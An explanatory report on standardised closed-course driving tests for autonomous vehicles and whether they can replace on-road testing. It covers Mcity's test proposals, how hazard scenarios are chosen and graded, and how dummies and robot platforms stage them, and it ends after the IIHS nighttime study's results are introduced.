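# Standardised closed-course driving tests for autonomous vehicles, and whether they can replace on-road testing

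## What a closed-course driving test is and what it might replace

A closed-course driving test puts a self-driving vehicle through staged hazards, such as a child stepping into the road, on a site closed to the public, with a fixed procedure and a pass mark. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this hazard at Mcity, a mock town with traffic lights and roundabouts that the University of Michigan runs in Ann Arbor. A Tesla Model 3 using the company's Full Self-Driving software drove down a test road at 20 mph. A child-sized dummy stood on a robot platform low enough for a car to drive over. The testers tracked the car with a precise satellite-positioning unit they had fixed to it, and sent the platform across the road, away from any crosswalk, when the car reached a chosen distance. The car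 stopped, although it received no signal from the testers and had only its own sensors to detect the dummy.

The team ran five variants of that crossing, plus five of a dummy car turning left across the Tesla's path, and the Tesla passed all ten. Liu and colleagues presented these runs only as a demonstration that outsiders can test a commercial car this way. In a simulated copy of Mcity, the same team put Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving program, through 33 variants of the pedestrian crossing, and it failed 26. In one of those failures, the pedestrian started 14.7 metres from the car, which the researchers rated as low-risk. The car didn't brake until it was very close to the pedestrian, never braked harder than 2.5 metres per second squared (about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity), and hit the pedestrian.

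The Tesla and Autoware belong to different categories, whatever their test scores. Autoware is an automated driving system (ADS), which means hardware and software that do the whole driving task within stated limits, without a person supervising. Driver assistance means features that steer, brake or accelerate while a person stays responsible and must watch the road. Full Self-Driving, despite its name, was driver assistance at the time of the test. *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (Krisher, 2024) reports that owners had to be ready to intervene at any moment. Engineers often describe this distinction using the levels defined by SAE International, a standards body. Level 2 is driver assistance, Level 4 is an ADS that works only under certain conditions, and Level 5 is an ADS that can drive wherever and whenever a person safely could.

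The operational design domain (ODD) of an ADS is the set of conditions in which it is meant to drive, such as its roads, speeds and weather. It can be very narrow. *Mcity ABC Test* (Peng, 2019) gives the example of driverless shuttles on the Michigan campus, which ran at 12 mph, and May Mobility vehicles in Detroit, which ran at 25 mph. Such vehicles kept to carefully chosen and mapped areas, stopped running in bad weather and always had a safety attendant on board. The ODD also determines what a fair test includes. *Conducting the Mcity ABC Test* (Peng, 2020) notes that a shuttle may not need to be tested on a roundabout if its route has none.

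A scenario is a type of traffic situation, such as a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. A test case is a scenario with every value fixed, such as how far away the pedestrian is, how fast they walk and when they set off. Autoware's 33 variants were all test cases of a single scenario. Autoware passed seven, so an examiner who picked only those seven would have reported that it copes with crossing pedestrians.

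### Three activities called on-road testing

People use "on-road testing" to mean at least three different things, and whether a closed course can replace it depends on which of them they mean.

Development driving means running an unfinished ADS on public roads to find and fix its faults, usually with a safety driver, a trained person who must take over when the ADS errs. Detroit saw two examples in the autumn of 2026. Kast and Grainer (2026) reported in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had begun a test phase with no one driving. A month later, in WJR's *Tesla Cybercabs Join Waymo in Detroit's Robotaxi Race* (2026), the car critic Henry Payne said the city appeals to the companies because it has four seasons and they want their vehicles to work in all of them. To replace this kind of driving, a course would have to bring out the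 same faults that traffic and weather do, including faults that nobody thought to test for. Weather alone is a serious obstacle. In 2019, Peng knew of no test facility that could control it across a large number of scenarios, and judged that building one would cost too much.

A road exam is a set drive in public traffic, which an examiner or authority judges before granting approval. Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, noted that American authorities test human drivers' eyesight and knowledge of the rules indoors, but test their driving skill in actual driving. A closed-course test could replace a road exam more easily than it could replace longer on-road testing, because it only has to reveal as much about the vehicle as a short drive around town would. On some points it may reveal more, since a course can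 simulate events that an examiner cannot arrange in public traffic, such as a child running into the road.

In-service monitoring is the collection and reporting of safety data from vehicles already in use. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, collects reports of crashes involving self-driving vehicles. A closed-course test takes place before most of that driving. It could replace monitoring only if a pass predicted the later crash record reliably enough that no one needed to check it, and if the software, which manufacturers keep updating, stayed the same after the test.

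### Proposals for a driving test, 2015 to 2026

Sivak and Schoettle, of the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, made an early case for licensing self-driving cars. They noted that sensors, maps and software would differ between manufacturers, that prototypes still had difficulty in rain and snow, and that a computer might not recognise a flooded road or a fallen power line. Google had driven 1.2 million miles, but all the mileage it had disclosed was in and near two cities it had mapped in detail.

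Sivak and Schoettle did not think the rest of the human licensing system applied to self-driving cars. American states let teenagers work up to a full licence through easier driving, on the theory that practice in daylight prepares a person for driving at night. Sivak and Schoettle argued that a car either has the hardware and software for night driving or it doesn't, and driving in daylight won't add them. They did allow for a restricted licence that excluded, for example, night and snow until the manufacturer had updated the vehicle and it had passed an unrestricted test. This is roughly an ODD combined with a test. CIO's *Will self-driving cars pass road tests?* clarified that they meant a test for each new model, not for every car. They didn't specify whether the test would be on a track or a public road, so their paper can't be counted for or against replacing the road exam.

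Srikanth Saripalli (2018), an engineer who builds autonomous shuttles, proposed giving human test drivers and self-driving cars the same scenarios over many trials, and certifying any car that does at least as well as the people. His essay, reprinted in Scientific American as *Before Hitting the Road, Self-Driving Cars Should Have to Pass a Driving Test*, models this on drug regulation, where regulators approve a medicine on its results even when no one fully understands how it works. His scenarios included temporary construction zones, wrong-way drivers and police officers whose directions contradict the traffic lights. Most people would accept human performance as a fair pass mark, but if good cars and good drivers both nearly always avoid the hazard, it would take a great many trials to measure any difference between them.

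Saripalli proposed that autonomous vehicles pass his test before being sold. Until then, he wrote, companies should be free to try whatever they liked on closed tracks, and on public roads if a safety driver was ready to take the wheel. He also thought no test track matched the country's actual roads. His test would therefore complement the driving companies do during development without restricting it.

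The Mcity ABC Test would apply much earlier, before prototypes go on public roads. Huei Peng, then Mcity's director, published the concept in January 2019, ten months after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and asked whether such prototypes should have to meet a minimum standard first. The letters ABC stand for the test's three parts.

Accelerated evaluation covers car following, lane changes and left turns, which account for seven of the top ten crash situations on NHTSA's list. Testers start from records of how people drive, then make the surrounding traffic more aggressive and risky, so that the vehicle quickly meets dangerous situations it would otherwise meet only over a very long distance. This uses a statistical method called importance sampling, which makes rare events common in the test and then weights the results to reflect how often those events naturally occur.

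Behaviour competence is the part closest to a driving exam. Mcity's researchers and partner companies compiled 50 scenarios from published lists, including Waymo's and those of several Chinese cities. They chose 35 for near-term work because these matched major crash types and fitted on the Mcity site. Sixteen of the 35 were enough for slow shuttles that follow a fixed path.

Corner cases are at the edge of the ODD. Peng's example was a vehicle at its highest speed, with the most obstructed view, meeting a pedestrian who is running as fast as a pedestrian can. He conceded that the test equipment of the day could not reproduce some of the hard cases on Waymo's published list, which included joggers zigzagging across the street.

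Peng kept simulation out of the ABC Test because developers guard their simulators and the packages often don't work together. He expected a track assessment to take weeks, not years, but he did not think it was enough. He wrote that automated vehicles must at some point face "the ultimate trial of traveling on public highways". Mcity (2019) also presented the test as one part of a three-part approach, alongside simulation and on-road evaluation. The ABC Test was therefore meant both to precede road driving and to complement it. Unlike Saripalli's plan, it came before development driving as well as before sale. Peng complained in 2020 that in many states a developer could apply to test on public roads and start with little oversight and no independent check. Requiring the test at that point would expose the crudest faults on the track instead of the street, but it would replace only a little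 development driving, the earliest and worst of it.

Progress from concept to practice was slow. The University of Michigan's *First demonstration of Mcity's test concept for highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes a remote demonstration of seven of the 50 scenarios to industry and policymakers. The seven included a deer beyond a blind curve, a car door opening into traffic and a pedestrian crossing against the signal.

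Two years later the course served as a checkpoint for shuttles bound for Detroit's streets. The city had signed a $2.4 million contract with May Mobility to carry older and disabled residents. University of Michigan's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023) describes several months of tests at Mcity, followed by high-speed runs at a second proving ground and then driving on the streets. Even after passing the track tests, each shuttle would still carry a trained operator. The university disclosed a financial interest in May Mobility, which had begun as one of its startups, so the testing fell short of the independent check that Peng had asked for.

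By then Mcity had reorganised its programme into two tests. The Driver Licensing Test stages scenarios to check basic competence, and the Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic. In October 2024 Henry Liu, Peng's successor as director, called for a national driver's test that self-driving vehicles would have to pass before they could travel on public roads. Krisher reported that Liu wanted the test to show that a vehicle can turn left without a green arrow, halt at a stop sign, and notice and yield to a small pedestrian. Liu left open whether the test should be compulsory or voluntary. He argued that a company confident enough to deploy on a large scale should find it easy, but granted that no test could prevent every crash. This test, too, would come before road driving, and Liu did not suggest that it would make later road driving unnecessary.

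In a 2025 article in The Hill, *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*, Liu and his colleague Greg McGuire argued that the Driver Licensing Test assesses vehicles through "on-road competency tests", just as states assess new drivers. The wording is confusing because they also said that anyone could run the test at suitably configured sites around the country. "On-road" seems to describe the skill rather than the place. A new human driver shows that skill to an examiner in traffic, whereas the vehicle would show it on a closed site. In effect, their course replaces only the road exam. As evidence that self-driving cars make roads safer, they cited insurance claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving.

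Most of these proposals called for a test that a vehicle must pass before it enters public roads or the market, with plenty of driving still to follow. None proposed keeping self-driving cars off the road until a track had proved them safe, or abandoning road driving as a source of evidence.

The Michigan group has since moved its test to a later stage. In a filing to the US Department of Transportation, the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (2025), with Liu as its contact, described the competency test as a "behavioral floor" before large-scale deployment. The institute also asked for city-scale simulation, a national registry of near-misses, fuller data recorders in vehicles, and new tests whenever the software changes. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) renamed the Driver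 Licensing Test the Behavioral Competency Test, still likened it to a human licence test, and again placed it before large-scale deployment. Waymo's expansion may explain the shift. By early 2026 the company was already carrying the public in ten American cities, so it was too late to require a test before its first mile on the road.

Published track results are still limited. Liu and McGuire wrote that they had put a range of commercial systems through the licensing test and found deficiencies in several behaviours. But the only commercial car whose track results appear in Liu, Wang and colleagues' *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) is the Tesla, with the same ten runs as in 2025. The federal regulator is nevertheless pursuing the idea. According to AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA plans new autonomous vehicle safety requirements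 by 2028*, the agency intends to seek comment on behavioural competencies and objective tests for self-driving vehicles, and to have final requirements by 2028.

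## Choosing the hazards and turning them into test cases

To build the Driver Licensing Test, Liu and colleagues chose 14 scenarios, reduced each to a few numbers that a tester can set, and used recordings of real traffic to decide which values were realistic. This gave them 723 test cases. Every step involved judgements that affect which vehicles pass.

### From crash records to a list of scenarios

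DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), a methods paper from a directorate of the French transport ministry, describes two ways to draw up a list of scenarios. One is to generate them in bulk, by combining road layouts, manoeuvres and types of road user, and then select the most representative or the most severe. The other is to ask experts, who may work from crash statistics or from what driving examiners look for. Bulk generation demands mathematical rigour that is difficult to achieve, while it is hard to show that an expert list is representative.

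The Michigan list relies mostly on expert judgement. Liu and colleagues started from the library Peng compiled for the Mcity ABC Test and picked 14 scenarios suited to city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and sunny or cloudy weather. Eleven involve another vehicle. In eight of these, the other vehicle cuts in, leads the test vehicle through a start and a stop, drifts over from the next lane or the oncoming lane, turns left or right across the test vehicle's path, joins a roundabout, or stands at an angle partly blocking the lane. In the other three, the test vehicle turns left, turns right or joins a roundabout while the other vehicle has priority. Two scenarios have a pedestrian crossing the road, one at a crosswalk and one away from it, and the last has a traffic light changing from green to yellow.

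The team compared this list with crash records from Washtenaw County, which contains Ann Arbor, and reported that it matches 71.5% of urban crash types. They had limited time and money, and offered the 14 scenarios as a demonstration that others could extend rather than as a complete list.

### From a scenario to test cases

"A car cuts in" is too vague to stage, so Liu and colleagues defined it by two numbers, the gap between the vehicles and the difference in their speeds when the other car begins to move sideways. The other car then holds its speed and follows a fixed curve into the lane, whatever the test vehicle does, so the tester has only those two numbers to set. The pedestrian scenarios also have two numbers, the distance to the pedestrian and the pedestrian's speed. The traffic light scenario has only one, the number of seconds the vehicle is from the stop line when the light changes.

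Engineers call the verbal description a functional scenario, the version with ranges a logical scenario, and the version with fixed values a concrete scenario. Here, "test case" means a concrete scenario. An international standard, ISO 34505, also covers the step from scenarios to test cases.

To find realistic ranges for the cut-in, the team extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic. These show which combinations of gap and speed are common, rare or absent from the data. For the roundabout scenarios, the team used drone footage of roundabouts in Germany, so those parts of the Michigan test reflect German driving.

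Drawing cases at random from these recordings would produce a very easy test, because most cut-ins need hardly any response. The team therefore calculated how hard the test vehicle would have to brake to avoid a collision in each possible case, and compared this with how hard human drivers had braked in the recordings. The comparison gave five risk levels. The boundaries below come from the 2026 revision, in which Liu and colleagues published them for every scenario they graded.

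| Risk level | Compared with recorded human braking | Braking needed for a cut-in (m/s²) | Braking needed for a pedestrian (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Gentlest 20% | Under 0.27 | Under 0.33 |
| Low | Between the gentlest 20% and the hardest 10% | 0.27 to 1.96 | 0.33 to 1.96 |
| Medium | Hardest 10%, except the top 1% | 1.96 to 4.41 | 1.96 to 3.78 |
| High | Hardest 1% | 4.41 to 7.06 | 3.78 to 7.06 |
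| Infeasible | More than tyres can deliver on a dry road | Over 7.06 | Over 7.06 |

When an oncoming car drifts into the lane, the researchers grade the case by how many seconds the test vehicle has to change lanes, rather than by braking. Where vehicles cross paths at a junction or roundabout, the test vehicle can avoid a collision by braking or speeding up, so they work out a measure for each.

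They discarded the trivial cases, which would reveal nothing, and the infeasible ones, which no vehicle could pass. In 2025 they divided the remaining cases into cells and used the centre of each cell as a test case, with more cases where the risk was high. The number of cases per scenario ranged from 33, for the pedestrian away from a crosswalk, to 84, for the vehicle blocking part of the lane. They ran every case three times because this kind of software does not always respond the same way to the same situation. The test therefore takes 2,169 runs, which is manageable in simulation but a lot of work on a track. For the 2026 revision they changed the sampling method and raised the total to 783 cases.

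### A pedestrian 14.7 metres away

The case that Autoware failed, with a pedestrian 14.7 metres ahead, shows how much a grade depends on speed and reaction time. To stop within distance d from speed v, a vehicle needs a steady deceleration of v²/2d. At an illustrative speed of 8.94 m/s (20 mph), which is how fast the Tesla drove on the Mcity track, a vehicle that brakes without delay needs 8.94² ÷ (2 × 14.7), or about 2.7 m/s². This is firm braking and makes the case medium-risk on the Michigan scale.

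If the vehicle takes one second to react, it covers 8.94 metres in that time and has 5.76 metres left to stop. It then needs to brake at about 6.9 m/s², just under the 7.06 m/s² that Liu and colleagues take as the limit on a dry road. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, which they use elsewhere as typical of a human driver, it would have only 1.3 metres left and would hit the pedestrian unless the pedestrian moved out of the way first. The risk levels don't account for reaction time, only for the braking needed, so a typical driver may be unable to stop in time in a case labelled medium.

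The researchers called the 14.7-metre case low-risk because Autoware drives more slowly. The 2026 revision gives its speed in the pedestrian scenarios as 5.0 m/s. If it was going that fast in the 2025 run, it needed to brake at only 0.85 m/s² to stop in time. At 2.5 m/s², the hardest it braked, it could have waited nearly two seconds before braking, so its brakes were strong enough. Detection errors don't explain the failure either, because the researchers bypassed Autoware's object detection and supplied the true positions of other road users. They concluded that the software fails to recognise that a pedestrian intends to cross when there is no crosswalk, and in this case it braked too late.

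A side effect of this method is that slower vehicles face pedestrians who step out much closer to them. Testers cannot set the speed of a vehicle that drives itself, so they measure how fast it goes on an empty road and generate the cases from that speed. By the same formula, a pedestrian case becomes high-risk at about 10.6 metres for a vehicle doing 8.94 m/s, but only at about 3.3 metres for one doing 5.0 m/s. This makes the cases equally hard for both vehicles, which is sensible when the aim is to test reactions. On a real street, though, the distance at which a child steps out does not depend on the vehicle's speed, and a slower approach is one of the best protections. A course meant to compare vehicles would also need some cases with fixed distances, so that a cautious speed improves a vehicle's result.

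### Cyclists, motorcyclists and bad weather

None of the 14 Michigan scenarios includes a cyclist or a motorcyclist. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has many more scenarios for vulnerable road users, meaning people with no vehicle body around them, such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. *AEB / LSS Vulnerable Road User Systems*, the protocol used from 2023 to 2025 by ANCAP, Euro NCAP's Australasian counterpart, sets out nine scenarios for pedestrians, seven for cyclists and five for motorcyclists.

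In one of the pedestrian scenarios, a child runs out from behind an obstruction. In others, an adult walks along the road ahead, crosses a side road as the car turns into it, or is behind the car as it reverses. The cyclist scenarios include a rider who emerges from behind an obstruction and one who passes a parked car just as someone opens its door. For a car turning across the path of an approaching motorcycle, ANCAP lists nine speed combinations, with the car at 10, 15 or 20 km/h and the motorcycle at 30, 45 or 60 km/h.

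Many of the scenarios also specify where the car would hit the dummy if nobody braked, at 25%, 50% or 75% of the car's width. An adult who walks out from the near side and would be hit at the 25% point has only just entered the car's path, so the car has less time to recognise the danger than it would at 75%. The Michigan team's two numbers, distance and walking speed, also determine the point of impact, but the team doesn't cover the possible impact points systematically.

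These scenarios would suit an ADS, but the procedure would need to change. Euro NCAP and ANCAP use them to rate driver assistance such as automatic emergency braking, so the tester brings the car to a set speed on a set path and checks whether the system intervenes. An ADS chooses its own speed, so a good one might slow down beside a row of parked cars before any child appeared, and the planned emergency would never arise.

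The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical specification for closed test site of intelligent connected vehicle Part 1*, a draft for public comment, lists 44 test items for self-driving passenger cars. Some apply only to city streets, some only to expressways, and some are optional. The items cover traffic signals and signs, tunnels, toll lanes, roadworks, junctions without lights, pedestrians and cyclists, emergency avoidance, parking, and handing control back to a person.

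Several of the Beijing scenarios test whether a vehicle can cope when other road users behave unexpectedly. A cyclist crosses at 10 to 20 km/h, stops in the middle of the test vehicle's lane for at least two seconds, and then rides on. An electric two-wheeler pulls out from the kerb and cuts in front. In another scenario, the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary car, while a third car is in the left-hand lane less than three metres behind the test vehicle, so swerving left is dangerous too. For vehicles with nobody on board, the Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation adds deliberate failures of the camera, radar, lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance), electronic controls and power supply, each at 30 and 60 km/h with an obstacle ahead, whereas the Michigan scenarios include no comparable failures.

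However, the timing is less demanding than Michigan's. In the Beijing emergency with a pedestrian, the dummy starts to cross when the vehicle is 3.5 to 4.5 seconds away. At 60 km/h, the highest speed limit for this scenario, the vehicle would be at least 58 metres away and could stop by braking at no more than 2.4 m/s². That is in the lower part of Michigan's medium-risk band, and the high-risk cases start at 3.78 m/s². A vehicle could therefore pass the Beijing test comfortably and still fail when a pedestrian steps out 1.5 seconds ahead of it.

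Night and weather get much less attention. The standard Beijing tests take place on a clean, dry, flat road in good weather and normal light. An annex for vehicles that need a night test specifies street lighting of 5 to 50 lux. Tests in rain, snow and fog repeat the same scenarios in that weather, but the specification sets no amounts, so one site could test in drizzle and another in a downpour and both would comply. ANCAP has a full annex on testing in low light, but the Michigan team did not include night tests.

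### What a rigorous course would contain

The September 2024 workshop behind DGITM's paper produced much longer lists of situations than any of these, including many that no existing test covers. Combining the workshop's lists with the Michigan, Euro NCAP and Beijing scenarios gives a reasonable minimum set of scenarios for each class of road user.

| Road user | Situations to stage | Values to vary |
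|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Crossing at a crosswalk and away from one; a child running from behind a parked vehicle; walking along the lane; crossing a side road as the test vehicle turns into it; standing at the kerb without showing whether they mean to cross | Distance, walking speed, adult or child, direction of approach, time in view, point of impact |
| Cyclists and e-bike riders | Crossing, with and without a stop in the lane; riding ahead; emerging from behind an obstruction; going straight on as the test vehicle turns right; riding against the traffic; falling off | Speed, position in the lane, suddenness of any change of direction |
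| Motorcyclists | Braking or stationary ahead; approaching as the test vehicle turns left; overtaking in the next lane; filtering through slow traffic as the test vehicle changes lanes | Closing speed, braking, position in the lane |
| Drivers of cars and lorries | The 11 Michigan situations; pulling aside to reveal a stationary vehicle; running a red light; driving the wrong way; following too closely | Gap, relative speed, braking, presence of vehicles alongside and behind |

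Testers would also need to repeat much of this with a sensor disabled, and at night, at dusk and on a wet road if the vehicle's ODD includes those conditions.

Some of the situations DGITM's participants proposed don't involve an imminent collision. For example, a vehicle passing a group of children on the pavement should slow down even if none of them steps into the road. DGITM considers simple rules, such as stopping at a stop sign, less challenging than vague ones, such as how to merge from a side road. It recommends deriving scenarios from the most general principles of the French highway code, such as "do not be surprised and do not surprise others". This is sound advice, but it makes the examiner's job harder, because it is more difficult to record whether a vehicle surprised anyone than whether it hit something.

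The main objection to a course this thorough is that it requires too many runs. The Michigan team needed 33 cases to cover two variables in one pedestrian scenario. Adding three more variables with two values each (adult or child, day or night, hidden or in view) would multiply that by eight, to 264 cases, or 792 runs at three runs each. When the team tested the Tesla on a real track, it had time for only five cases per scenario. No site could physically stage the full set for every vehicle and every software update.

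DGITM proposes a useful division of labour in which the regulator publishes broad families of scenarios and the manufacturer explains which of them lie outside its ODD. For the rest, the manufacturer identifies the most severe versions its vehicle can handle. Whoever runs the tests can then pick values at random within those limits. Track tests would still cover only a sample of the possible cases, but the manufacturer would not know the sample in advance.

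### How much of the danger the list covers

The 71.5% figure is less certain than it looks. In the 2026 revision, Liu and colleagues say the same 14 scenarios cover 63.3% of all crashes reported in Washtenaw County in 2021. They also explain more fully that the scenarios include every type of collision between vehicles that the county records (head-on, angle, rear-end and sideswipe), plus crashes with pedestrians. The remaining 36.7% must be other kinds of crash, presumably including cars that leave the road on their own and collisions with cyclists.

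In both percentages, a whole crash type counts as covered if any scenario resembles it. Every pedestrian crash in the county counts as covered because of two scenarios, both with a pedestrian crossing in daylight in front of a vehicle going straight ahead. That includes a crash where a child runs out from behind a van after dark, although the test has nothing like it. The percentages are also shares of all crashes, so minor crashes count as much as fatal ones.

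Test cases may also leave parts of a scenario uncovered. For the 2026 revision, Liu and colleagues assumed that a vehicle which passes one case will very probably pass others with similar values. They drew a neighbourhood around each case, smaller where the risk was higher, and added cases until they could state with 95% confidence that a vehicle passing them all has the skill being tested. But in their worked example, the cut-in, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero, so the 95% figure is based on an assumption about how vehicles behave rather than on measurements. DGITM makes a similar assumption when it suggests that a vehicle able to handle the most extreme version of a scenario can handle the milder ones.

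The Michigan team's own results give some reason for doubt. In the scenario where an oncoming car drifted into Autoware's lane, the team ran each of the 51 cases three times. Collisions occurred in 37 cases, but there were 109 in total rather than 111, so at least one case had different outcomes with the same settings. The other 44 runs ended without a collision even though Autoware never steered, and 20 of those were high-risk while only six were low-risk. There may simply have been more high-risk cases, but a grade based on what a human driver would have to do is evidently a poor guide to which cases this software will fail.

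The choice of cases may even determine which scenarios a vehicle passes. Autoware passed six of the 14 scenarios in both versions of the study, but only four were the same. In the revised version, it passed the cut-in, which it had previously failed and which now had fewer cases. It failed two scenarios it had previously passed: its own left turn, where the number of cases rose from 53 to 91, and joining roundabouts, where the number stayed at 40. The number of cases therefore can't be the whole explanation.

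A list based on human crashes can also miss mistakes that machines make and people don't. Liu and colleagues found two examples when they tested Autoware in continuous simulated traffic instead of separate scenarios. At a small roundabout, another car edged slightly into its path, and Autoware planned a way round it and then got stuck. At a junction, it stopped on a green light for a car facing a red light on the cross street, because its software for predicting other vehicles' movements ignored traffic lights. The researchers acknowledged that the roundabout fault would be hard to find with separate scenarios, since it appeared only when the two cars were in a particular position. The scenario method that DGITM reports from Japan may do better here, because it starts from the ways sensors can fail to detect something instead of from crash records.

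Early crash reports also suggest that self-driving cars can have a different pattern of accidents. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) studied reports from September 2014 to March 2017 and found that self-driving test cars were rear-ended about twice as often as conventional cars. Those vehicles are long out of date, but a vehicle that brakes unexpectedly can still cause a crash without hitting anything. Liu and colleagues recognise this danger and measure excessive caution, but none of their 14 scenarios includes a vehicle behind the one under test, so an ADS that braked hard for no reason would pass.

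Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that testing should not concentrate on rare cases, in reply to the general complaint that a list of familiar situations misses the strange ones. They base this on the claim that over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happen with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. They cite *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), which does not state that figure in its text. Its closest figures are for crashes at roadworks or the scene of an earlier incident (about 5%) and crashes involving inattention or poor driving (1.8%). Subtracting both from the total leaves about 93%, which may be how Liu and colleagues arrived at their figure.

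Even if the figure is right, it only weakly supports the argument. Of the 2,100 crashes that Abdel-Aty and Ding counted, 1,001 involved driver assistance, not an ADS. "No unusual road conditions" also overstates how ordinary the conditions were, since 27% of the crashes happened when the weather wasn't clear, and 11% happened in rain. Besides, most driving is ordinary, so most crashes would happen in ordinary conditions even if unusual ones were far more dangerous per mile. The figure is a good reason to test everyday driving thoroughly, as the Michigan team does, but it doesn't show that a course can leave out unusual conditions.

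In the same study, Abdel-Aty and Ding matched 548 ADS crashes with human drivers' crashes at similar places and times. The odds that a crash involved an ADS were about five times higher at dawn or dusk than in other light, and about twice as high when the vehicle was turning. Because the study compares only crashes, it doesn't give the risk per mile, and the estimate for dawn and dusk is imprecise, with a range from 2.6 to 10.8. But the results suggest where an ADS is weak relative to people. The Michigan test already includes left and right turns but has no runs at dusk. Dusk runs would be a better addition than more daylight cases.

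## Staging the hazards with dummies, robots and virtual traffic

To run a test case on a track, a team has to bring a dummy and a car to the same spot at the same moment in every run. Most of the equipment was developed for testing driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking, and most published measurements of the equipment's performance also come from those tests.

### From the positioning unit to the recording

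AAA, the American motoring association, gives one of the fullest descriptions of the process in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). The testers first fitted the car with a unit that measures its position and speed 100 times a second, or once every 11 cm at 40 km/h. The unit combines motion sensors with satellite signals corrected by a base station at the site.

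The unit sends these readings over a wireless link to a low robot platform that carries the dummy. The platform tracks its position to within 2 cm and stays within 5 cm of its path. It can reach 80 km/h, but it can't brake harder than 0.6 g. The test cars braked at just over 1 g, so a dummy on this platform could not imitate a full emergency stop.

The dummy has to start moving at a precise moment. AAA's dummy started four metres to the side of the car's path, accelerated to a walking pace of 5 km/h over the first metre, and held that speed for the other three. This took about 3.6 seconds if it accelerated steadily. For the middle of the bumper to hit the dummy if a car doing 40 km/h didn't brake, the platform had to set off when the car was about 40 metres away. A car going 1.6 km/h too fast, the most AAA allowed, would arrive 0.14 seconds early, when the dummy was still 19 cm short of the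 meeting point, unless the platform corrected for it. AAA repeated any run in which the car or the dummy strayed outside its limits during the last five seconds.

AAA's driver held the accelerator steady, but a self-driving vehicle controls its own speed. At Mcity, Liu and colleagues had the platform carrying the dummy adjust its movement until its distance and speed relative to the Tesla matched the test case. The platform then kept a constant speed, whatever the Tesla did. If it had kept adjusting, the dummy would have slowed down whenever the car braked and stayed on a collision course.

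A car that steers itself may also take a slightly different line each time. For junction tests, ASEAN NCAP's *Test Protocol for Basic Driving Assistance*, from Southeast Asia's car-rating programme, therefore has testers send the car through three times with no target. They use the average path to set the collision point.

Testers have to record what happened and whether the car or the driver caused it. AAA used a roof camera to confirm contact, a microphone to pick up the car's warning sound, and a brake pedal sensor to prove that the driver had not intervened. ANCAP measures impact speed at the moment the car's outline meets an imaginary box around the dummy. ASEAN NCAP also has testers record the software version, without which a result means little once the manufacturer updates the car.

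### Making a dummy look human to sensors

The dummy is a soft target, a stand-in for a person, bicycle or car that looks real to sensors and that a car can hit without damage. The usual specification is ISO 19206, a series of international standards. In the part on pedestrians, ISO (2018) recommends that hitting the dummy at 60 km/h cause no more than cosmetic damage to the car.

A dummy has to meet different requirements for each type of sensor. For cameras, it needs human proportions, skin-coloured surfaces that don't shine, and ordinary clothes, for which ISO recommends a black T-shirt and blue jeans. Lidar detection depends on how well the dummy's surface reflects infrared light. For radar, the dummy must return an echo about as strong as that of a real person of the same size.

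Radar also measures speed, and a walking person's legs swing faster and slower than the body. The echo therefore contains a spread of speeds, called the micro-Doppler effect, so a moving dummy needs legs that swing in a natural gait. ISO (2020) has a similar section on the cyclist dummy's turning wheels and pedalling. A human heat pattern is optional, and the dummies in common use in 2018 lacked one, so they could not fairly test a vehicle that relies on a thermal camera to find people in the dark.

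The platform carrying the dummy should be as hard to detect as possible. ISO recommends that its colour be close to that of the road and that the dummy's shoes be no more than 25 mm above the surface. AAA's platform raised its dummy by about 75 mm, so even careful testers don't always meet the height recommendation.

The 2018 standard specifies only two dummies, a man of average size and a child of six or seven. ISO (2025) added small children, including infants. ISO registered a revision of the pedestrian standard in October 2024. ASEAN NCAP has gone further for its region, with a motorcycle carrying a child, a fallen scooter rider, a cow and a wild boar.

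A dummy that meets the specification may still reflect radar differently from one day to the next. In *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation*, a study for NHTSA, Rossman, Kearns and colleagues (2025) drove two car radars towards a new adult dummy and a new child dummy, both stationary, in ten sessions, taking the dummies apart and rebuilding them between sessions. Their readings of metal calibration targets hardly changed, so they concluded that the variation in the dummies' readings came from the dummies.

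The researchers compared the echoes with an example range that ISO gives for pedestrian dummies. With the radars at three heights, the more up-to-date of their two methods, the adult dummy stayed within the range in every session when it stood side-on, as a crossing pedestrian does. When it faced the radar, the share of readings within the range fell to 35% in one session. The child dummy was less consistent, and its side-on share fell as low as 57%. ISO sets no minimum share, and the example range is for an unspecified radar, so these figures don't mean the dummies are unfit for use. They suggest that a crossing adult is the easiest pedestrian to stage reliably, and that a team should recheck its dummy after rebuilding it, which is necessary after a hard collision.

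### Clothing, light and surroundings

The best evidence that tests with a standard dummy can mislead comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk at night. They dressed the dummy in black, in white, in a reflective running jacket, or in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, which help human drivers recognise a moving person.

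The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The Subaru Forester hit it once, while the Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. This table shows how much the Honda and the Mazda slowed on average with low-beam headlights.

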